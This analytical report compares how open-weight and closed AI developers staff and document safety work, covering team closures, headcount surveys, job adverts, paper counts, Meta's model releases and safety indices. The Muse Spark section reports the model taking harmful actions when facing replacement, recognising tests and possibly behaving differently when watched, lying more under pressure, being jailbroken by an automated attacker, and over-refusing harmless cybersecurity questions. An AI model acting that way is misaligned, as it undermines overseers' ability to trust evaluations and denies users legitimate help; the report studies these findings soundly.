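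The two sides agree that OpenAI divided at least some of the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now had an overview of the work. Facebook had given much the same reason in 2021 for having a Responsible Innovation team, which Meta disbanded a year later. Whether OpenAI closed its team may depend on how "team" is defined, but dividing the work could still make it easier to miss a danger that spans two subjects.

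| Team | Change | Size near the end | Where staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Eliminated in March 2023 | About 7, down from about 30 | Most had moved to other teams, and the rest lost their jobs |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Ended in May 2024 | About 25 | Other OpenAI teams, though several researchers left |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Ended by February 2026 | 7 | Other OpenAI teams |
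| OpenAI, Preparedness | Reorganised by August 2026, closure disputed | Unknown | Existing teams, by subject |

Outside scrutiny of open models cannot explain the first two closures. Microsoft was hurrying to sell closed models, and OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. The two changes in 2026 came after gpt-oss, but OpenAI's most capable models were still closed, so people who downloaded gpt-oss could not have taken over testing those closed models.

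### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot

Alibaba has the clearest known safety organisation of the four. The Future of Life Institute describes two layers, one in the team that builds Alibaba's Qwen models and the other in the company's general security team. Having two layers has an advantage over a single central team, because closing one would leave the other. But it also makes Alibaba's total safety effort hard to measure, because the general security team protects many products unrelated to Qwen.

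Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, does some safety research for its products and has systems for responding to incidents. The institute found it more open about its practices than other Chinese developers. Much less is known about DeepSeek's safety staff. The institute did not assess Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, so even less is known about its safety organisation.

| Developer | Known safety organisation | Known cut to a safety team | Main appeal |
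|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen model team and company security team | None | State regulation |
| Z.ai | Product safety research and incident response | None | State regulation |
| DeepSeek | Little known | None | State regulation |
| Moonshot | Little known | None | Unclear |

The third column is weak evidence that these companies kept their safety teams. Platformer had a recording of Montgomery's meeting, and Kahn had six sources familiar with the Superalignment team. A Chinese company could close its safety team without any comparable account becoming public, or it might never have had a safety team.

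These developers value their communities for reasons other than safety oversight. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that researchers at Chinese labs see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad. Many also argue that letting others adapt the models sustains a community that produces further innovation. That argument supports outside help with development, but it would not by itself give a company a reason to employ fewer safety staff.

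The institute faulted Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for deferring to the state on safety, and called leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". A company that waits for instructions may do little safety work of its own, but it is relying on the state rather than on community volunteers. Regulation can also increase internal work, because companies need staff to carry out the rules.

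China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. A developer of either kind of model that did only what the measures required might employ many people to filter forbidden content and few to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

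Limited resources are another possible explanation, at least for the smaller companies. Meinhardt and colleagues noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power than Alibaba and concentrate on a single flagship model. Safety tests compete with training for the same chips. OpenAI refused chips to its safety researchers despite being much richer, so a smaller lab might well do the same without considering what outsiders would test.

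### gpt-oss, Gemma and xAI

Some developers, including OpenAI, keep their best models closed and publish the weights of others. OpenAI internally tested a version of gpt-oss deliberately trained for malicious tasks. It then published the weights in August 2025 and opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes for outsiders who found previously unreported flaws.

The contest looks more like a supplement to OpenAI's internal safety work than a replacement for it. OpenAI had already done its own tests, and it paid for the outside help, so the prizes were part of its internal safety effort. People also had to judge the entries. Contestants began work only after the release, so their findings could help with the next model or give other developers a new test, but could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. OpenAI's testing before release was therefore the hardest part for outsiders to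 replace.

Google has published the weights of its Gemma models since February 2024, while keeping its more capable Gemini models closed. It tested the Gemma models itself and released safety tools for people who build products on them. When it launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said it tested more capable models more intensively. Under that policy, Google could test Gemma less than Gemini because Gemma is less capable, even if it expected no help from outsiders.

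A developer with closed models can also use its existing safety staff when it publishes weights. The people who write tests for Gemini can run many of those tests on Gemma, which costs much less than building a new team. Gemma therefore shows that a developer can release open weights and still do substantial internal safety work, but a company with only open models may find it harder to pay for that work.

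Google's record before Gemma is another reason not to blame open weights for every loss of safety staff. Platformer reported that Google fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, in 2020 after she published a paper critical of large language models. Several leaders in her department then left. The conflict began with her criticism, more than three years before Google first released Gemma.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the opposite of OpenAI and Google in one respect. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025 but has mostly offered its newest models as closed products. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Missing evidence may mean only that xAI disclosed little, but the institute also found serious gaps in its testing and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

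xAI has published a safety framework, unlike Mistral, which has a safety team but no framework. Neither document nor team is a reliable sign of the other. If xAI does have few safety staff, open weights are a poor explanation, because the community cannot examine the weights of its newest closed models. The company may simply have given safety work a low priority.

### What the comparison can show

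If open-weight developers were replacing internal safety staff with outside users, they would cut the people who test and train models after attracting a community of those users, while similar closed developers kept theirs. If open developers cut these jobs by 30% and closed ones by 20%, openness could account for about 10 percentage points of the open developers' cut, provided the companies were otherwise alike. The other 20 points would need an explanation that applied to both groups.

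The closest comparison to Meta's RAI is Microsoft's ethics and society team, which was of similar size at its peak and also worked largely on products. Meta, the open developer, and Microsoft, the closed one, both combined transfers with job cuts, but in the opposite order. Microsoft moved most of its team to other jobs in the reorganisation of October 2022, four months before Meta released the first Llama model, and laid off the last seven or so in March 2023. RAI first lost staff in Meta's company-wide layoffs, and Meta then moved most of those who remained to other units.

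The companies also defended their decisions in similar terms. Montgomery wanted more of the work inside product teams, Meta wanted RAI's staff closer to core products, and OpenAI wanted Superalignment's work inside its research teams. Axios noted in 2024 that Google had also reorganised safety staff and that all these companies preferred spreading the work to keeping it in a separate unit. Critics answered that a dedicated team was more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. A separate team does not guarantee either, since the Superalignment team could not get enough chips even though a company founder led it.

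Competition is a likely common cause. Leike complained that products had come first, and Montgomery described pressure to launch them quickly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, some citing what competitors might do. A promise to pause is different from a safety team, but these changes show that open and closed developers face some of the same pressures.

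Even so, Microsoft may have closed its team because it was in a hurry, while Meta may have been more willing to disperse RAI because it trusted outside developers. The similarity between the two companies' actions makes a special explanation for Meta less necessary but doesn't disprove it. The teams also had different jobs, since Superalignment did long-term research and Mission Alignment communicated with the public. Neither is a good match for a team that tests models before their weights become public.

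Counting closed safety teams would mislead, because a company can only close a team it has built. Large, established companies had more teams to close, and they are the ones whose reorganisations journalists follow. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were all founded in 2023. A count would make them look more committed to their safety teams than Microsoft, which had about 400 people working on responsible AI at the end of that year.

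Age alone doesn't explain the differences in safety staffing either. xAI is young and keeps its newest models closed, yet it shows little sign of a safety team, which suggests that a new company can neglect safety whether or not it publishes weights. But Anthropic, founded only two years earlier and also closed, has extensive safety staff. The founders' priorities may matter more than age or openness. The effect of openness is also hard to separate from that of country, since most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and work under the same national rules.

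With so few companies, even a perfect pattern could be a coincidence. Suppose there were six developers, three open and three closed, all far more alike than the real companies are, and three of them cut their safety teams. There are 20 possible sets of three, and only one consists of all the open developers, so chance alone would produce the pattern that best fits the critics' claim one time in 20. Cuts at two open developers and one closed developer would be almost no evidence for the claim, because chance would produce a pattern at least that favourable to the critics half the time.

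Following one company through a change of policy would be more informative. The Chinese technology company Baidu is a promising case because its chief executive had strongly defended closed models before it published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes partly to pressure from competitors' open releases. If Baidu's records showed that it reduced model testing soon after the release, while its budget and the law stayed much the same, that would be stronger evidence for the critics than another safety team closure at Microsoft or OpenAI would be against them.

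## Headcounts, surveys and job adverts

No open-weight developer publishes the several years of staffing figures needed to follow it through a change of release policy. Outside observers have instead used surveys, estimates, job adverts and counts of research papers, none of which can show whether a developer cut safety staff because it relied on outsiders. Z.ai counted different teams in its two figures for technical safety staff, so the apparent halving over seven months does not establish that it made cuts.

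### The Future of Life Institute's survey

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks companies about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, such as interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers) and testing for dangerous capabilities. Companies name each team, describe its work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. The question doesn't cover policy writers or moderators.

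In the July 2026 edition, only Z.ai gave a headcount. It reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Meta named its preparedness and AI security teams, OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic listed several teams, but none of the three gave team sizes. Google DeepMind returned the survey but did not answer this question. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey.

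Mistral's silence about the size of its safety team is poor evidence that the team is small. A company with few safety staff has a reason to withhold the number, but OpenAI and Anthropic withheld theirs too, and both have sizeable teams.

The institute put the same question in both of its 2025 editions.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Declined to say | 20–30, in three teams | 10+, in one team |
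| xAI | 4, in two teams | No figure | Did not respond |
| OpenAI | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic | Did not respond | No figure | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | Did not respond | No figure | No figure |
| Meta | Did not respond | Did not respond | Two teams, no figure |

In July 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that the matter was confidential. Its December answer covered the evaluation, safety and post-training teams. Post-training turns a raw model into a usable product, and much of that work has little to do with safety. If 12 of the people in the December total belonged to the safety team, that team could have been the same size in July. "10+" also has no upper limit, so both answers are consistent with a staff of 25 or with a real cut.

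The survey's wording has stayed the same, so it could show change over time, but only if companies answered every time and counted the same teams. Meta first answered after it had set up MSL, so even if it had given a number, there would have been no earlier one to compare it with.

### Bloomberg's estimate

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count AI companies' safety staff from outside. She called the result a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives her figures as about 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

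Mentat points out that the column did not define safety work or explain how Olson counted it. The average also covers very different companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If those numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

Olson's estimate can serve only as a baseline, because she left out Meta and Mistral, and the four companies she covered keep most of their best models closed. If 3.4% of Mistral's more than 800 employees worked on safety, it would have about 27 safety staff, but the actual number is unknown. The same calculation makes little sense for Meta, because so many of its employees work on social media and advertising.

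A single estimate cannot show a trend, and repeated estimates could mislead readers who look only at the percentage. According to Mentat, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If a company with 200 safety staff among 4,000 employees grew to 8,000 employees, including 100 more safety staff, their share would fall from 5% to 3.75% even though their number had risen by 50%.

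### Job adverts and the size of the field

Careers pages are public, so anyone can save and compare them over time. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed open roles at the same four companies for the research group Epoch AI. Over a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's adverts and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in March 2026.

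The analysis has no category for safety, and OpenAI would have few safety openings to count. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings there for work on custom chips, about 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 openings, including about 50 in research. Safety researchers would be some fraction of those 50, so a handful of new adverts could look like a change of strategy.

Job adverts can show how a company's hiring plans change over time, but not how its actual staffing does. Denain and Hutcheson caution that an advert may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet. Adverts also miss dismissals and transfers, which matter most here. Mistral's adverts for safety staff show that it was recruiting in 2024 and 2026. A similar analysis of its saved careers pages could show whether safety's share of openings rose or fell as the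 company grew.

A 2025 estimate of the AI safety field came to about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them technical, compared with about 400 in total in 2022. Its author listed organisations and estimated each one's staff from its website. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. It omits Mistral and includes one research group twice.

The field estimate gives one staff figure per organisation, so its growth curve rises when someone founds a new organisation but cannot show whether Meta enlarged or cut a team. It is more useful as a rough count of outsiders, with about 530 technical staff left after excluding the 90 people at those four companies. Many of them do theoretical work or study closed models, so far fewer are available to look for flaws in any one company's weights. The estimate also misses volunteers and academics who work on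 safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

### Safety papers

Research papers are easier to count than people, and several counts include Meta. The strictest is in the index, for which the Future of Life Institute extended researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's list of technical safety publications relevant to extreme risks. For 2023 to May 2026, the extended list has 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or xAI.

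The list includes no Meta papers from 2023, 5 from 2024, 1 from 2025 and 3 from the first five months of 2026. The rise in 2024 came after Meta dispersed RAI, but RAI had worked mainly on fairness, which the list would mostly exclude. Most of the research behind the three 2026 papers probably began while Meta was still publishing its main models' weights, although critics could read the papers as a sign of renewed effort because they appeared around the time Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. One productive researcher could also account for a change this small.

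Z.ai reported at least ten technical safety staff and Mistral has a safety team, yet neither has a publication on the list, so a developer without papers may still have safety staff.

A much looser count, from ETO's research statistics page *AI safety*, puts Meta at 124 articles from 2019 to 2024, almost level with Alibaba's 125 and well behind Google's 363 and Microsoft's 326. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model picks out the articles using a "very broad definition" and sometimes includes irrelevant ones. An article counts for Meta if at least one of its authors works there. The count of 9 covers different years, but the broad definition probably explains most of the gap.

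ETO gives each company one total for the whole period, so a reader cannot see what happened after a particular release. Comparing editions doesn't help, because ETO probably changed its data or methods between them. Google published more safety articles than any other organisation in the data up to 2023 but came seventh in the data up to 2024, a fall too steep to be likely to reflect a real drop in Google's interest.

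In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies, including Meta, and six universities. A search for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation" matched roughly half of them. A language model then rejected most of the matches, leaving 1,178 papers, or 12% of the original set. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

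Strauss and colleagues found outsiders continuing work that companies had apparently dropped, which resembles what the critics describe. Companies' research had shifted towards alignment and testing before release, while work on ethics and bias, once RAI's main subject, now came only from universities. But four of the five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI) mostly offer closed models, so they are unlikely to have dropped the work because they relied on people who download weights. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

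Strauss and colleagues' data go back to 2020 and can show broad trends, but they are weak on Meta because the researchers collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's. They also found signs that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The drop was sharpest at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. A company can publish less about safety without reducing the number of people who work on it.

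*How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a LessWrong post, is better designed for tracking a company over time. It uses a language model to classify publications by title and estimates how the share about safety changes. But it covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Who counts as safety staff?

The field estimate gave OpenAI 15 technical safety staff in 2025, and Mentat's figure for 2026 was about 200. OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its safety staff thirteenfold in a few months, so the two figures must largely describe different groups of people.

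Whether a loss is visible also depends on which group is counted. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Those departures might barely have changed a count that also included everyone in moderation, policy and product testing.

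An imaginary company has 4,000 employees, including 40 alignment researchers, 60 people who test models or train them for safety, 80 who write and enforce misuse policy, and 220 content moderators. Over the next year, it moves 20 of the testers and trainers into alignment research and changes nothing else.

| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of employees | Number a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
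| Alignment researchers only | 40 | 1% | 60 |
| Also model testers and safety trainers | 100 | 2.5% | 100 |
| Also misuse policy staff | 180 | 4.5% | 180 |
| Also content moderators | 400 | 10% | 400 |

The company's safety share is 1% or 10%, depending on the definition. The loss of a third of its testers and trainers matters more to the critics' claim, but none of these totals shows it, because the narrowest count rises by half and the others stay the same. Testing is the job that people with downloaded weights can most easily do, so any replacement of staff by outsiders should appear there first.

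### Figures that would test the claim

A proper test for Meta would need the number of people in each safety job at the end of every year from 2022 to 2026. These counts would cover the last months before Llama, the open releases that followed, the closed release of Muse Spark and its reopening. The second-hand figures for RAI stop just before Meta dispersed the team, when they would have become most useful. Counting people by their work rather than their team's name would also show whether those who moved to generative AI kept working on safety.

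Headcount alone would not be enough. The invented figures below show a company before it first publishes a model's weights, and three versions of the following year.

| | Model testers | Product reviewers | Other staff | Internal tests per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 50 | 50 | 900 | 100 |
| After substitution | 30 | 50 | 900 | 60 |
| After company-wide cuts | 40 | 40 | 720 | 80 |
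| After automating tests | 30 | 50 | 900 | 120 |

Company-wide cuts are easy to recognise because every group shrinks by a fifth. Substitution and automation produce identical staffing, so they can be distinguished only by the number of tests. Test counts are a crude measure, since 120 automated tests may find less than 60 careful ones. The company would also need to disclose its spending on contractors and outside evaluators, who do not appear in its headcount.

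The timing of staffing changes could also mislead. A company that plans to publish weights in the summer may stop hiring testers in the spring, so the date of the decision matters more than the date of the release. A testing team may also shrink after a release only because it has finished testing that model. The fairest comparison is between successive models at the same stage, such as the month before each launch, alongside the same figures from a closed developer.

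Microsoft has come closest to publishing such a series, with totals for its responsible AI staff in 2023 and 2024, but it did not break them down by job. The Future of Life Institute could collect much of the missing data by asking companies how many people they have in each job on a fixed list.

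## Safety work documented in model releases

After Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, its published safety documentation grew with Llama 3 in 2024, became much thinner with Llama 4 in 2025, and was longest with Muse Spark in 2026. Most developers that publish their best models' weights document less safety work than the three leading closed developers do, but some closed developers also document little.

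### What documents can and cannot show

A published test is evidence that someone designed it, ran it and interpreted the results. If a company dismissed the people who ran one type of test, it would probably stop publishing those results, so a test missing from the next model's report could be a sign of cuts that headcount figures don't show. The documents also cover successive models at about the same stage.

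Companies choose what safety work to publish. They may withhold good work because the details would help attackers. Meta gives this reason for not describing all of its safeguards against weapons misuse. Companies may also leave out weaknesses for fear that the admission will be used against them in a lawsuit.

A longer report can reflect less safety work. Suppose a company drops a study that occupied five people for three months and replaces it with twenty automated tests that one person can run in a week. The next report will probably be longer, although the work behind it has fallen from fifteen person-months to about a quarter of one. The kinds of work a report describes are a better guide to the effort behind it than its length.

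### From Llama 1 to Muse Spark

Llama 1 was a research model, and the paper Meta published with it in February 2023 has only a short section on harms. Meta ran standard tests of how often the model produced toxic text, repeated stereotypes or stated common falsehoods. It reported no red teaming and no training to make the model refuse requests.

Meta gave safety far more space in its Llama 2 paper that July. Its red team of more than 350 people included employees, contract workers and outside vendors, with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and responsible AI. At first, each member found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that produced a harmful answer from the smallest model. After further training of the model, the rate fell to 0.45.

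For Llama 3, whose paper appeared in July 2024, Meta added uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model. In one, 62 Meta employees tried hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In the other, pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either trial. Meta was still training the largest Llama 3 model in April 2024, so it must have tested that model after dispersing its Responsible AI (RAI) team. The red team still included specialists in responsible AI.

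Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a model card, a short document describing the model, but without a research paper like those for earlier Llama models. In the card, Meta listed weapons of mass destruction, child safety and cyberattacks as its main concerns. It said it had tested for these risks but published few details.

| Model | Main risks tested | People reported | Outside testers | Safeguards |
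|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | Toxicity, bias, falsehoods | None | None reported | No safety training |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Harmful content, crime, bad advice | More than 350 red teamers | Contractors and vendors | Safety training |
| Llama 3, July 2024 | The same, plus weapons and cyberattacks | 62 volunteers in the hacking trial | Subject experts, not named | Safety training and separate filters |
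| Llama 4, April 2025 | Weapons, child safety, cyberattacks | None | Subject experts, not named | Safety training and separate filters |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, behaviour | Two teams, without sizes | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Refusals, misuse detection, monitoring of users |

None of the figures for people is a count of safety staff. The 350 people included outsiders, and the 62 were subjects in an experiment.

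Meta documented more kinds of testing for Llama 3 than for Llama 2, although Llama 3 should have suffered first if dispersing RAI had badly damaged the company's model testing. The release with little documented testing came seventeen months after the dispersal. Critics could argue that the effect was delayed, because experienced people left and nobody repeated their studies. But a rushed launch or greater legal caution would also produce a short document, and Meta may have run tests that it never described.

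Uplift trials disappeared from Meta's model releases. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of one for Muse Spark, although Meta rated that model a higher weapons risk before safeguards than Llama 3. But none of the nine companies in the institute's index had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run them for Claude Opus 4.6 but left them out for Opus 4.7. If closed developers dropped the same expensive test, reliance on people who download weights is a poor explanation for Meta's decision to drop it.

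Fairness is also less prominent in Meta's reports. Meta tested Llama 1 for bias, but no heading in the Muse Spark report's table of contents mentions bias or fairness, which had been RAI's main subject. The content safety chapter may cover some of it.

### The Muse reports

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, is 158 pages long. Meta tested several forms of the model, including the public Meta AI assistant with all its filters. It also tested a version that had not been trained to refuse requests, so that testers could see what the model was capable of.

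The most serious finding concerned chemical and biological weapons. On some tests of laboratory troubleshooting, the model did substantially better than human experts. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack, so it rated the unprotected model high-risk. It then added safeguards that it judged reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Meta AI refused 98% of one set of dangerous biology questions, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4.

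In addition to refusals, Meta looks for people who repeatedly try to misuse the assistant and monitors users' behaviour over long periods. Both measures require Meta to run the model itself, so neither would cover a downloaded copy.

Meta concedes several weaknesses in Muse Spark. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got past the model's safeguards in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of how models behave when their goals conflict with their instructions or they face replacement, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while the other two models took none. Extra caution also led the assistant's faster mode to refuse 30% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

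Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. In Meta's follow-up, the model's output mentioned possibly being tested in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found some effect on behaviour in three of twenty evaluations, none of which had influenced the decision to release the model. Apollo therefore found a problem that qualified Meta's own results, and Meta's staff then had to investigate it, as complementarity predicts.

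Meta's 158-page report on Muse Spark gives precise scores for weapons and hacking but no figures for content safety, such as how often the assistant breaks its rules on everyday harms, though Meta says it tested this extensively. Meta also didn't test what happens when someone maliciously retrains the model, because users had no access to the weights. That is reasonable for a closed model, but it leaves out the test most relevant to an open release.

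Meta's next report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026), was far shorter. It covers a version that reasons for longer and uses several copies of the model at once. Meta repeated only the tests it thought longer reasoning might affect. It assumed that the new version matched the original in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, because people could use it only in a chat window without the necessary tools. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, the honesty score fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. A short report is defensible for a variant of a model that a company has already tested, but the assumption about cyberattacks would not hold for a version with downloadable weights.

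The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers a larger change, since outside developers could now connect the model to their own tools. The model's success rate on one set of hacking challenges had risen from 65.4% to 92.9%, and Meta could no longer rule out high cyber risk without safeguards. The model had also become much harder to misuse. Successful attacks on the main jailbreak test fell from 25.2% to 0.5%, and harmful actions in the test of conflicting goals fell from 47.7% to 1.1%.

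In July, Meta reported 25.2% for the original model on a test where its April report had given 44.6%. Meta had probably changed the attacks or the settings, so comparing the April figure with the updated model's 0.5% would exaggerate the improvement. Even the drop from 25.2% to 0.5% was large for ten weeks, which suggests that people at Meta spent the time fixing weaknesses they had already published.

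Meta also advised developers using the model to add their own safeguards, such as strict limits on which tools it may use. Meta therefore gave deployers some responsibility for the safety of a closed model, while also doing extensive safety work itself.

### Stanford's transparency index

Stanford's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores thirteen companies on how much they disclose, not how safe their models are. It has 100 questions, worth one point each, about the resources behind a model, the model itself and how people use it. Only ten deal directly with the model's risks and the measures taken against them, though a few others cover related topics such as bug bounties and reports of misuse.

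Meta's score fell from 60 points to 31 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). Four mostly closed developers lost much less: Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6 and OpenAI by 14. The researchers had changed the questions, so any single fall is hard to interpret. However, the new questions applied to every developer, so they probably do not explain all of the extra loss at Meta and Mistral.

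The points may have little to do with safety, though the result seems to support the critics. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, gives Mistral zero on each of the first 26 questions. These all concern training data and computing resources, so a company could answer them without employing any safety researchers.

Participation also affects scores. In 2024 the researchers required companies to submit reports on themselves, and many disclosed new information in them. In 2025 some companies did not submit reports, so the researchers compiled what they could find. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies that did not. Meta did submit a report, on Llama 4, so its low score is harder to attribute to a lack of participation.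 Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

The five companies that Wan and colleagues counted as open average about 50 points, against about 35 for the other eight, so publishing weights did not lower scores in general. IBM and AI21 Labs account for this lead, averaging 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Mistral was not in the open group because the index assessed its Medium 3 model, so its steep fall is poor evidence of how it documents the models whose weights it publishes.

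### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is more relevant to the question because it grades safety practices. Until 3 June, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them for each area, and then averaged the six areas.

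| Company | Weights of flagship model | Answered the survey | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Closed | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Open | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Closed | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Closed | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Open | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Open | No | 0.33 |

Risk assessment is the area most relevant to the critics, since people with downloaded weights can test a model themselves. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in this area. The institute found no published tests of whether the models it assessed could help with weapons or escape human control. That is a serious gap in the public record of all three companies with open flagships. The companies may not have run such tests, or may have run them without publishing the results. The institute acknowledges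 that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators, so nobody can tell exactly what determined a grade. Some of the evidence also needs to be read carefully. On a set of five safety benchmarks, Mistral averaged 0.67, the lowest of the eight companies with scores, partly because it scored only 0.14 on a social bias test. Google's Gemini scored zero on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores. Leaving out the bias test for Mistral too would raise its average to about 0.81, level with Z.ai and DeepSeek.

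The experts also credited Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but according to the institute's own evidence, the Meta AI programme covers only privacy and security problems.

### Openness, size and silence

Publishing weights affects a company's score on two of the index's indicators, in opposite directions. One favours companies that stop users from removing a model's safeguards, which a developer can hardly do once the weights are public. The other, on privacy, favours companies that let people run the best model on their own computers. Both belong to an area with nine indicators. If all nine counted equally, going from the lowest to the highest score on one would add 4.3 ÷ 9 ÷ 6, or about 0.08, to a company's overall score. Openness itself can therefore explain little of the gap between Mistral and the leaders.

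Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion. Z.ai, whose flagship model is open, scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba, whose flagship is closed, and xAI scored below both. On a benchmark of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse, Z.ai's model refused 94%, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a developer can evidently train an open model to refuse such requests. Mistral's model refused 40%, which is consistent with the weak safeguards in its first model, though this benchmark is much larger than the set of 178 prompts.

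The institute applied the same standards to companies of all sizes, so a small company like Mistral had to staff testing and documentation from a much smaller workforce than Google's. This is fair for judging danger, since a harmful model is no safer because its developer is small, but less fair for judging how hard a company is trying. Even so, size cannot explain why Alibaba, a very large company, scored no higher than Z.ai.

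Answering the survey was one of ten indicators in another area and would add at most about 0.07 to the overall score if all ten counted equally. Not answering could indirectly lower a company's score by more than that, because companies used their answers to supply evidence on other indicators, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Z.ai answered and Alibaba did not, yet their scores differ by only 0.01, so answering does not guarantee a better grade.

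Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but its grade rose only from D to D+. Part of the rise in rank came from xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Closing its flagship model could have directly added about 0.08 to Meta's score, and less after subtracting the credit it lost for private use, while the step from D to D+ is about 0.3. The higher grade more likely came from Meta's new safety report, more detailed framework and first answers to the survey, all of which Meta could have supplied for an open model.

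Closing the model also reduced the outside evidence about it. Muse Spark had no scores on any of the index's four sets of safety benchmarks, and Meta was the only company missing from them. Meta had released the model in April only through its own products, without the programming interface that outside testers normally use. Anyone could have downloaded Llama 4 and run the same tests. Meta's grade therefore depended more on its own account than it would have with an open flagship.
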